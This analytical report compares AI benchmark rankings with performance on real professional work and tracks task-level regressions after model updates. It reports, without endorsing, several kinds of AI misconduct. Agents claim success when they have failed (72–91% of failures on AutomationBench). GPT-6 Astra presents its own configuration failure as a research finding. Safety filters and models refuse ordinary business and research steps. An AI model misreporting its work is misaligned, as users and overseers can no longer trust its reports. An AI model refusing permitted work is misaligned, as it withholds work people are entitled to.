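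For the same activities, the rankings from real and generated requests had an average correlation of 0.67, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 26%. When all the requests were generated, the rankings from two different sets of 20 activities had an average correlation of 0.86, or a flip rate of about 16%. Replacing real requests with generated ones therefore changed the order more than replacing the activities did. These estimates are rough because they come from ten models and 50 requests per activity, but they suggest that a buyer should test models on real requests from its own staff or customers, not just on invented examples about the right subject.

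The method of analysis can also produce an unusually high correlation. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between general ability and the rankings in professional law, accounting and medicine, a flip rate of about 4%. The analysis estimated all subjects together and used information from each to estimate the others, which pulls their rankings closer. *CoEval* (2026) ranked six models separately on clinical, legal, programming and mathematics tasks. The average tau between these rankings was only 0.19, a flip rate of about 40%, and the overall leader came first in just one of the four. Six models form only 15 pairs, so this figure is uncertain too.

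### Saturated scores and too few tasks

A ranking can't predict much if many of its entries are tied. This was a problem in a 2025 contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compared the public leaderboard with results on hidden tasks involving types of equipment the teams had not seen. The contest had a planning track, where teams changed how the agent planned its work, and an execution track, where they changed how it carried out a fixed plan.

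For the 20 planning entries, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69, which implies that about 25% of pairs reverse order between the two rankings. For the 13 execution entries, the correlation was −0.13, which implies that about 54% of pairs reverse, so public scores predicted the hidden order slightly worse than guessing.

The execution result is weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% interval in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which corresponds to a flip rate between 73% and 35%. The public and hidden tests had only 11 tasks each, so each task was worth 9 points, and the 13 entries had only five different public scores. In planning, four teams tied for the lead with 8 of 11 tasks solved, so the public leaderboard could not show which was best.

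Chance could explain the largest changes. If an agent solves 55% of such tasks on average, the standard deviation of its score on 11 tasks is √(0.55 × 0.45/11), or 15 points, and that of the difference between two such scores is 21 points. The leader in public execution scores fell from 8 solved tasks to 5, a drop of 27 points, or 1.3 standard deviations. The organisers had also chosen each team's entry by its best public score, so the winner's curse made some drop likely.

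All teams in the contest used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so it ranked scaffolds and prompts rather than models. The results are a reason to be cautious about small public tests, but they don't show that model rankings fail to predict performance on industrial work.

Models also score close together on some kinds of work even when no score is near the maximum. Wan and colleagues found that the ten models they tested differed most in advising or instructing people and least in activities such as keeping records. Ranking models on record-keeping therefore takes more examples, and the differences may be too small to matter.

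### The spread of model strength

The flip rates in these studies are not directly comparable, because some studies mix very weak and very strong models and others compare models of similar strength.

| Comparison | Systems | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translated and original tests (Thellmann and colleagues) | 29 models, from under 2 to over 70 billion parameters | 5.5–24.5% |
| Artificial and real library texts (Bommarito) | 24 embedding models | 12–18% |
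| Average of other benchmarks and an economic benchmark (Zhu) | 96 configurations | 16% |
| Other published scores and a benchmark (Shan and colleagues) | 44 systems released after June 2026 | 17% |
| Public and hidden planning tasks (Patel and colleagues) | 20 agents using one model | 25% |
| Commonsense benchmarks and related tasks (Gevers and Daelemans) | 23 open models from 2022 to 2024 | 37–47% |
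| Public and hidden execution tasks (Patel and colleagues) | 13 agents using one model | 54% |

The translation study has some of the lowest flip rates partly because its largest models have more than 40 times as many parameters as its smallest. Removing even a few weak models can reduce the agreement. When Bommarito left out three of the weakest embedding models, the Spearman correlation with real catalogue records fell from 0.77 to 0.66. Although the commonsense study included models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, it had one of the highest flip rates, probably because its tasks were small and many of them differed in kind from the benchmarks.

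In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variance in the main factor. Removing that half with the range-restriction formula gives a rough estimate for buyers who compare models of the same age. The flip rate between the average of other benchmarks and an economic benchmark would rise from 16% to about 21%. For a shortlist with only a third of the original spread in general ability, it would rise to about 33%.

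## Which models lead in different kinds of professional work

A flip rate of about a third for a shortlist is an average over many pairs of models, so a buyer can't use it to see which current leader is better at which work. Several organisations tested the leading models of 2026 on tasks taken from real jobs. The leader differs from one set of tasks to another, and many leads are small enough to be due to chance.

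### Epoch's test on its own staff's tasks

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own job to AI models, which failed all of his tasks. Epoch then expanded the attempt into a regular test. For the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
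- the design of research projects

Epoch's staff wrote the tasks. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help. If a model met every item on a task's rubric, Epoch could leave that task to it.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with a rubric score of 65%, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a main finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Hong and colleagues suspect that the rubric items the models met were mostly the easier ones. The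 leading commercial models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with that.

The next round, in November, again tested six models, including the successors to both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempt.

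Anthropic's score rose 17 points in a few weeks, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. These results may not show how much each company's model improved, because Epoch may not have used the same tasks and rubrics in both rounds. Epoch changes the tasks as models improve. It removed a basic chart task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch replaced other tasks with harder ones before November, OpenAI's model could have improved without its score rising.

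Comparisons within a round avoid this problem, and their results differ from Epoch's general index in both rounds. In October the two leaders, Astra and Fable 5.1, tied on the work tasks, but Epoch's newer method of calculating the index gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). In November their successors roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the work tasks.

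With so few tasks, even a 17-point lead could be partly luck. If the November round also had 11 tasks, the gap between the two models would need a standard deviation across tasks below about 25 points for the lead to be significant at the 5% level. The standard deviation could plausibly be larger, because models that do well at coding can do badly at design.

The October leaders differed clearly on a narrower test, Chartography, which measures how well models read specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists GPT-6 Astra at 71%, just behind Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, and Fable 5.1 at 46.2%. An employer whose analysts spend their days on such charts would have had a strong reason to prefer Astra to Fable, which Epoch's average would not have shown.

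### GDPx and its two rankings

GDPx covers work at the edge of what models can do. SemiAnalysis built its 206 tasks with 14 specialised data suppliers, in 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, biology, cybersecurity, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI research that improves AI). SemiAnalysis left out fields such as government and real estate, where it expects advanced AI to matter less. By default, the finance and law tasks give no partial credit, and at launch almost every model scored zero on them.

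Claude Opus 5.5 led the launch ranking at 12%, but it did not lead every domain. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reported these leaders:

| Domain | Leader in early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quantitative trading, hardware design, chip design | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Recursive self-improvement, materials science | GPT-6 Astra |
| Biology, software engineering | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full |

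The domains average only 19 tasks each. If two models each solve 20% of such tasks and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 13 points. A narrow lead in one domain, such as Carbon's in software engineering, is therefore weak evidence that the model is better at that work. Astra's lead in self-improvement was more convincing.

Safety classifiers, filters that block some requests or send them to another model, affect the results in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October, with 171. But on GDPx, where blocked tasks lower the score, Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin, even though it was well behind the leaders overall. Kan and colleagues also think Carbon ranked first in biology because its filters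 are weaker.

A simple calculation shows how a filter can change first place. Suppose model A solves 20% of the tasks it is allowed to attempt, and model B solves 16% and attempts everything. If a filter blocks A in three of 11 equally large domains, its overall score is

20% × 8/11 = 14.5%

and B leads. Without those three domains, A leads by four points. More generally, if A's success rate is a and B's is b, A loses first place once the filter blocks more than 1 − b/a of the tasks. Here that is a fifth.

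SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking that leaves out the three affected domains. This helps the models whose filters intervene most, including Opus 5.5 and Astra at launch. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models dominate the top of this second ranking, and Carbon was the only other model close to the two leaders.

In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra (19.3%) and Fable 5.2 (16.4%) passed Opus 5.5 on the full ranking, where Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%. OpenAI was also first on a second late-November ranking, which excluded the affected domains. But that ranking also introduced partial credit, to get more information from the hard finance and law tasks. A model may therefore rank higher on it because of the missing domains, the partial credit or both.

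Kan and colleagues consider both rankings defensible. A laboratory that needs help with biology can't use an answer the filter blocks, so it should count refusals as failures. Someone comparing the models' underlying ability has reason to exclude them. Which ranking to use depends on the buyer's tasks, since a chip designer isn't affected when a model refuses questions about viruses.

A newer version can also refuse tasks in a different way. GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself declined tasks that the older filters had blocked. A buyer who looked only at the filters would have expected more improvement than there was.

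### AutomationBench and office workflows

Zapier, whose software connects business applications, tests models on tasks much closer to routine office work. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The 657 private tasks follow patterns in the work of Zapier's customers. Each task runs in a small simulated company with customer records, spreadsheets and email, and the benchmark as a whole includes 47 simulated applications.

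In one published example, an agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team:

1. It finds the correct record among three companies with almost the same name.
2. It converts €120,000 into dollars with the newest exchange rate in a spreadsheet that also contains an outdated one. The result is $156,000.
3. It looks up the customer's tier, where the older row is again wrong.
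4. It finds an email that explains which team handles which tier.
5. It checks for urgent support cases and discovers one under the parent company, which means that a second team needs the notice too.

A program then examines the final records and emails. In this example it makes six checks, three of them for messages that the agent should not have sent. The agent passes only if all six succeed, and its own report doesn't count. Agents often claim success when they have failed. In one analysis by Zapier, a Claude Opus model did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%.

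Gemini 4 models took first place in five of the six functions, including one where two Gemini models tied. Zapier doesn't list the number of tasks per function, but the percentages and the total fit 117 tasks in sales, 120 each in finance and human resources, and 100 in each other function. The lead in tasks is calculated from these inferred counts.

| Function | First place | Second place | Lead in tasks |
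|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon, 59.0% | Gemini 4 Argon, 58.1% | 1 |
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 64% | 4 |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 68% | 0 |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon, 46% | Gemini 4 Argon, 45% | 1 |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon, 65% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60% | 6 |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra, 43.3% | Gemini 4 Argon, 39.2% | 5 |

A lead of five tasks or fewer cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the leader solved everything its competitor solved and five more tasks, a 5–0 split would occur by chance one time in 16. Neon's lead of six in finance would be significant only if Carbon solved no finance task that Neon didn't. The figures therefore give little reason to prefer one Gemini model to another. Zapier's statement that scores usually vary by less than 1% between runs doesn't change this, because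 it concerns repeated runs on the same tasks.

The evidence for Google as a vendor is stronger, since its models hold the top two places in five functions. But Zapier shows each model at its best reasoning setting for each function, and Neon's best setting was low in operations, medium in finance and extra high in sales and marketing. Picking the best of several settings adds some luck to the score, which is the winner's curse described earlier. A company that uses one setting for everything may also not get these results.

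Safety classifiers affect results even on these ordinary business tasks. Fable 5.1's filter refused steps in 260 of the 657 tasks. Claude Opus 5 carried out those steps, and Fable then finished the task. Together they completed 31.4% of all the tasks. If the refused tasks were as hard as the rest, Fable 5.1 alone would have completed about 19%. Zapier excludes this combination from the ranking by function because it isn't directly comparable with a single model. Fable 5.2 also ran with a substitute available, as did Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on tasks they had refused, so some of the Claude results are for several models working together.

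This treatment of refusals suits buyers who would use the same substitute, but others need a score that counts refusals as failures. Zapier's cost per task for the combination includes only Fable 5.1, so the real cost is higher.

### Why Gemini leads one suite and trails on the other

Kan and colleagues attribute much of the public enthusiasm for Gemini 4 Neon to people whose work isn't difficult enough to show the advantage of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. The suites do differ greatly in difficulty. The best model scored 19.3% on GDPx, while the leading model for each function on AutomationBench scored between 43% and 68%.

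Difficulty alone can't explain the reversal. If one general ability determined all results, easier tasks would narrow the gap between Astra and Neon but not put Neon ahead. Some other factor must help Gemini on office workflows or hurt it on GDPx.

Strict marking can turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose a model must pass six checks to complete a task and has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. It will complete 0.9⁶ = 53% of tasks, while a model with a 95% chance on each check will complete 74%. A model that is only slightly more careful about outdated rows and hidden instructions could therefore lead AutomationBench by a wide margin, even if it were worse at designing chips.

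Training on very similar tasks may also contribute. Zapier has published a separate set of 600 tasks whose partial scores can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, but there is no evidence that Google used such training more than its competitors. An earlier benchmark of office work, *APEX-Agents* (2026), gives some support to the idea that Gemini models suit this kind of work. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash led in January with 24%. Gemini 3 Pro came fourth, so the advantage didn't extend to the whole family.

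Filters probably explain another part. They lower some OpenAI and Anthropic scores on GDPx, which makes Gemini's fifth and sixth places there harder to attribute to the scoring. On AutomationBench, an older model can take over a refused step, which may lower Claude's scores.

Both rankings can be correct if they apply to different kinds of work. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Carbon by 8.4 points on GDPx, which is about 2.4 standard deviations if we treat each task as either solved or unsolved and the two models' results as independent, so the lead is probably real. Google's strength on AutomationBench as a whole is probably real too, but the size of its lead over Astra and Fable in each function is unclear. A company has good reason to start with Gemini for updating customer records, but little reason to start with it for designing chips.

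### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of complete freelance projects, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with Scale Labs. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

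In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The paper's rates fit 38, 20 and 15 completed projects out of 240, so the two Fable 5 figures differ by less than one project.

Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 18 projects. Even if the two had succeeded on entirely different projects, the test from the section on sampling error would give 18/√58 = 2.4, which is hard to explain by luck. Any overlap would make the result higher. Opus 4.8's lead of five projects over GPT-5.5 can't pass the same test.

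The comparison is between whole systems, not just models. Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, both with an added tool for operating graphical programs. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The larger budget was meant to let Fable finish its projects, but its lead might be smaller for a client with only $50 to spend.

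The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which matched human evaluators much better on the order of models than on their scores. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, or a flip rate of about 14%. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, and current agents are weak at operating such software.

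### Opposite results on single coding tasks

Even within software engineering, a single overall score can hide large differences. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as assistants inside an integrated development environment, the program in which engineers write and test code. It used eight unpublished software projects created for the benchmark, with ten tasks in each. A model passed a task if its code passed all the tests for it. Each model attempted all 80 tasks five times.

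GPT-5.2 solved 95% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 88.75%. On a single attempt, Sonnet led with 87.5% to GPT-5.2's 85%. These leads, of five tasks and two tasks, are too small to rule out luck. Still, GPT-5.2 gained much more from retries than Sonnet did, so the number of retries a company allows may affect which model suits it.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Gemini 3 Pro were adjacent in the five-attempt ranking, with 85% and 80%. But on one task in a TypeScript project that handles events, Codex Max succeeded every time and Gemini never did. The result was reversed on a task in a Java project.

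A gap of 100 points sometimes overstates the difference between models. On the TypeScript task, Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed 91.7% of the individual tests in all five attempts, which is consistent with passing 11 of 12. Mateega and colleagues suspect that the models missed a detail such as the format of the output. An engineer might correct this in a few minutes, but an automated system that needs every test to pass could not use any of the three models' solutions.

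Repeated attempts make luck an unlikely explanation for these gaps, but they don't show that Codex Max is better at TypeScript in general. To judge that, a buyer needs results from several tasks of the same kind. When results were averaged by project, GPT-5.2 led on TypeScript, while Sonnet and Opus were consistently strong on C and C++. Each project had only ten tasks, so these differences are suggestive at best, and all of the models now have successors.

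### Which leads exceed sampling error

The margins below are in percentage points. For AutomationBench, the table includes the two functions with the largest leads in tasks.

| Suite | Leader | Margin | Tasks | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's staff tasks, October | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 11 | No |
| Epoch's staff tasks, November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17 over GPT-6.2 Astra | 11, if unchanged | Uncertain |
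| GDPx, late November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9 over Claude Fable 5.2 | 206 | No |
| AutomationBench, finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 5 over Gemini 4 Carbon | about 120 | Probably not |
| AutomationBench, human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.2 over Gemini 4 Argon | about 120 | No |
| Remote Labor Index, July | Claude Fable 5 | 7.5 over Claude Opus 4.8 | about 240 | Yes |
| IDE-Bench, five attempts | GPT-5.2 | 6.3 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | No |

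Only Fable 5's lead on the Remote Labor Index is clearly larger than sampling error. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 on GDPx is about 0.8 standard deviations if the two models' results are independent, so it is unclear which is better. Astra's 7.3-point lead over Opus 5.5, the leader at launch, is just over two standard deviations, so the change of leader in November probably reflects a better model.

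## What happens to a fixed task when a model is replaced by its successor

Companies that use an AI model eventually have to replace it because vendors withdraw old versions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen products built on language models. The company has to replace the models roughly every 12 months, while the tasks stay the same.

A successor usually does better on a general index, but it can do worse on a particular task. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, according to a study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou cited in *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026).

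### Gains minus regressions

A regression is a case that the older version handled correctly and its successor gets wrong. Let R be the share of all cases that regress, and G the share that only the successor gets right. Then

change in accuracy = G − R

Suppose 100 employees each use a model for ten recurring requests, 1,000 in total. The older version handles 700 of them correctly. Its successor handles 90 of the 300 that used to fail but fails on 60 of the 700 that used to work, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. If the 60 regressions fall at random, each employee has about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of avoiding them all. About 46 of the 100 employees will therefore have at least one request that used to work and now fails, even though the model is more accurate overall.

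The two accuracy figures only loosely limit the number of regressions. On 1,000 requests, accuracy could rise from 70% to 73% with no regressions, or with as many as 270 if the successor solves all 300 requests that used to fail.

Studies also define the regression rate in two ways. In the example, 60 regressions are 6% of all requests but 8.6% of the 700 that the older version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second definition, which they call the negative flip rate. One of their examples is a word problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated the weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen 3, answered $2,925, which counts only five weekday classes for the whole week instead of 25.

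### Telling regressions from chance

Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so comparing one answer from each version can suggest a regression where there is none. To avoid this, Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

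| Benchmark | Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 5.4 to 5.5 | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | 5.4 to 5.5 | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Omni-MATH hard | 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 5.4 to 5.5 | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
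| IFBench | 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others, whichever way overall accuracy moved. The difference between the two percentages doesn't exactly match the change in accuracy, because success rates move by different amounts and smaller changes don't count as reliable. To test whether chance could explain these results, Xu and Wu pooled both versions' answers to each question and split them at random 1,000 times. At least 95% of these splits produced no reliable change at all, so chance explains very little of the table.

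Some regressions only undo an earlier gain. On Omni-MATH, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on 15% of the problems, but worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%. A company that moved to Sol directly from GPT-5.4 would have seen far fewer regressions on this benchmark than one that moved from GPT-5.5.

Testing each version with a single answer is much less accurate than testing it with many. When Xu and Wu drew one answer at random from each set of 50, they saw 175 changes from right to wrong across all their comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and another 115 reliable regressions did not show up in the single answers.

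These rates probably overstate regressions on easy work. The researchers chose benchmarks with many questions that the models get right only some of the time. They rejected MMLU-Pro, for example, because only 2 of the 30 questions they tried were of this kind.

Cacioli used the reliable change index, a method from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient has really improved. The index divides the change in a score by how much such changes would vary from measurement error alone. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

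Cacioli had two pairs of small open models answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points; 79% of the questions showed no reliable change, 11.0% improved and 10.3% got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points; 72% of the questions showed no reliable change, 15.3% improved and 12.7% got worse. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while both improved in economics and psychology.

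The index can count chance variation as a change on questions that a model gets right about half of the time. For Llama, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as a change. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their results will differ by at least that much about half of the time. But most of the counted changes were larger, and 71% of Llama's were at least four answers in ten.

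Cacioli also compared the counts with chance by randomly swapping the two versions' results. For Qwen, the 254 questions that got worse were within the range that swapping produced, which had an upper limit of 299. This shows only that gains and losses were fairly balanced, not that the losses were noise. Swapping all ten old answers to a question with all ten new ones turns a loss into a gain, but the question still counts as changed, so with 560 changed questions, random swapping gives 280 losses on average. Xu and Wu's shuffling of individual answers is a better test of whether questions changed at all. The Llama result is hard to use because the counts in Cacioli's test add up to 591 changed questions, whereas the percentages above correspond to 426.

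Predicting which cases will regress is also difficult. Sheng and Lu found that on multiple-choice questions, regressions were concentrated where the older model had been unsure of its answer. This pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the older version clearly raised accuracy in only one of the cases they describe.

### Grading search results with two prompts

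Developers of search engines need to know how well each passage their system finds answers the user's query. Human graders are expensive, so developers increasingly give this work to language models, with a prompt that they have tuned and checked against human grades. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested whether such a prompt still works after the model changes. They used queries and passages from 2019 and 2020 that people had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3, and kept two prompts fixed while they replaced the model:

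- UMBRELA describes the grades and asks the model to think through several aspects of relevance before it grades the passage directly.
- EXAM works in two steps. A model first writes exam questions for each query. The model under test then rates how well the passage answers each question, and a rule converts these ratings into a grade. The oldest version in each model family wrote the questions for all its successors.

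The models came from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Yu and colleagues mainly measured exact agreement, the share of passages that the model and the human graded the same. On the 2019 data, the effect of replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini depended on the prompt. Exact agreement fell from 55.80% to 35.63% with UMBRELA but rose from 38.95% to 45.06% with EXAM.

Results in other families were also mixed. With UMBRELA, Qwen improved from version 1.5 to version 2.5, then declined in versions 3 and 3.5. With EXAM, it fell from 47.87% in version 2.5 to 15.15% in version 3, then rose to 56.43% in version 3.5. Llama improved at every step with both prompts. The best result with UMBRELA on the 2019 data, 58.12%, came from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024.

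Random variation between runs can't explain changes of this size. When Yu and colleagues repeated the 2019 grading three times with the Gemini Flash models, the standard deviation of exact agreement was below 0.1 points.

### How the upgrade reversed two vendors

The decline of GPT-5 Mini also changed which vendor's model was better for the task. These are the exact agreement rates of two OpenAI models and two Google models:

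| Prompt and data | GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA, 2019 | 55.80% | 42.70% | 35.63% | 47.61% |
| UMBRELA, 2020 | 60.26% | 44.23% | 38.71% | 53.31% |
| EXAM, 2019 | 38.95% | 44.81% | 45.06% | 52.22% |
| EXAM, 2020 | 50.40% | 52.88% | 51.44% | 54.12% |

With UMBRELA, GPT-4o Mini beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13 points on the 2019 data, but GPT-5 Mini lost to Gemini 3.5 Flash by 12. OpenAI's decline accounts for 20 points of this 25-point swing and Google's improvement for the other 5. The order also reverses on the 2020 data, and when GPT-4.1 Mini is used instead of GPT-4o Mini. With EXAM, Gemini leads throughout, but each family had its own exam questions, so the comparison between vendors partly depends on which model wrote better questions.

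The decline would matter much less to a developer who only needs the passages in the right order than to one who needs the exact grades. With UMBRELA, the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones fell only from 0.609 to 0.557 when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. GPT-5 Mini still separated better passages from worse ones almost as well, but it used the four grades differently. Qwen 3.5 had a slightly higher correlation than Qwen 2.5 (0.544 compared with 0.535), although its exact agreement was 22 points lower.

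### Regression rates in the grading study

Yu and colleagues also counted the passages that an older version graded correctly and a newer one did not. These are their rates with UMBRELA over both years, next to the change in exact agreement:

| Update | Regressions | Change, 2019 (points) | Change, 2020 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | +4.9 | +9.1 |
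| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | +7.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7% | +13.0 | +16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 22.6% | −15.4 | −10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | −20.2 | −21.6 |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but their rates must be shares of all passages. GPT-4o Mini graded 56% to 60% of the passages correctly. Losing 28% of those correct grades would lower exact agreement by at most 17 points, but it fell by more than 20. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

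The Llama figures fit the same interpretation. Llama 3.1 gained 21.8% of the passages over Llama 3 and lost 6.7%, a net gain of 15.1 points, which lies between the gains for the two years. A company that returns to an older model because it has become cheaper loses all the passages that the newer model gained.

EXAM produced more regressions than UMBRELA for most updates. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the rate was 11.5% under EXAM and 4.8% under UMBRELA. Yu and colleagues suspect that a small change in one of EXAM's many intermediate ratings can alter the final grade. The update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was an exception, with a rate of 11.5% under EXAM and 28.0% under UMBRELA, possibly because EXAM's detailed questions kept the newer model closer to the intended standard.

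To find out what went wrong, the researchers gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the reasoning of both versions for 4,933 UMBRELA regressions and 6,854 EXAM regressions, all from the Gemini Flash family. With UMBRELA, the newer version most often gave too much weight to one keyword or detail (31.3% of regressions). In another 13.9%, it applied the criteria too strictly, for example by rejecting a relevant passage that lacked a minor point. With EXAM, the newer version graded marginally relevant passages as completely irrelevant in 33.3% of regressions. In 18.3%, it reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning.

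A manual check of 50 cases supported these categories. The categories describe how the newer versions failed, but not what Google changed to cause the failures. The older versions may also have made the same kinds of mistakes on other passages, which the analysis didn't examine.

### Successors on other tasks

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, gave models 36 engineering and research tasks, such as speeding up a slow program within a few hours. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average three attempts per task. The researchers compared four models with their successors in the same scaffold, and one of the four declined:

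| Update | Older version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| MiMo v2 Pro to v2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax M2.5 to M2.7 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus to 3.6 Plus | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Qwen went from a tie for second place among these four vendors to a tie for last. The successors that improved overall did not improve at everything. MiMo rose from 0.45 to 0.64 on puzzles but fell from 0.27 to 0.18 on programs for graphics chips. There were only four graphics tasks, so that decline could be due to chance.

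The records of Qwen 3.6 Plus suggest that it managed its work badly. It often used up its time without submitting anything. In one task, it discarded a better solution than the one it submitted because it wrongly concluded that the better one broke the rules.

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise a target hidden in a picture, such as an animal drawn with text symbols or a word formed by a landscape. Average accuracy over 12 kinds of pictures fell from 22.25% for GPT-5.1 to 15.57% for GPT-5.5, while accuracy on ordinary animal photographs stayed at about 79%. More than half of the decline came from the animals drawn with text symbols. GPT-5.1 recognised about 143 of these 321 animals, and GPT-5.5 recognised only three.

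This decline also reversed the order of two vendors. GPT-5.1 was 3 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5.5 was 6 points behind Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models had to describe each picture and got credit only if they named the hidden target, so GPT-5.5 may have lost some points because it described the pictures more literally, not because it saw less in them.

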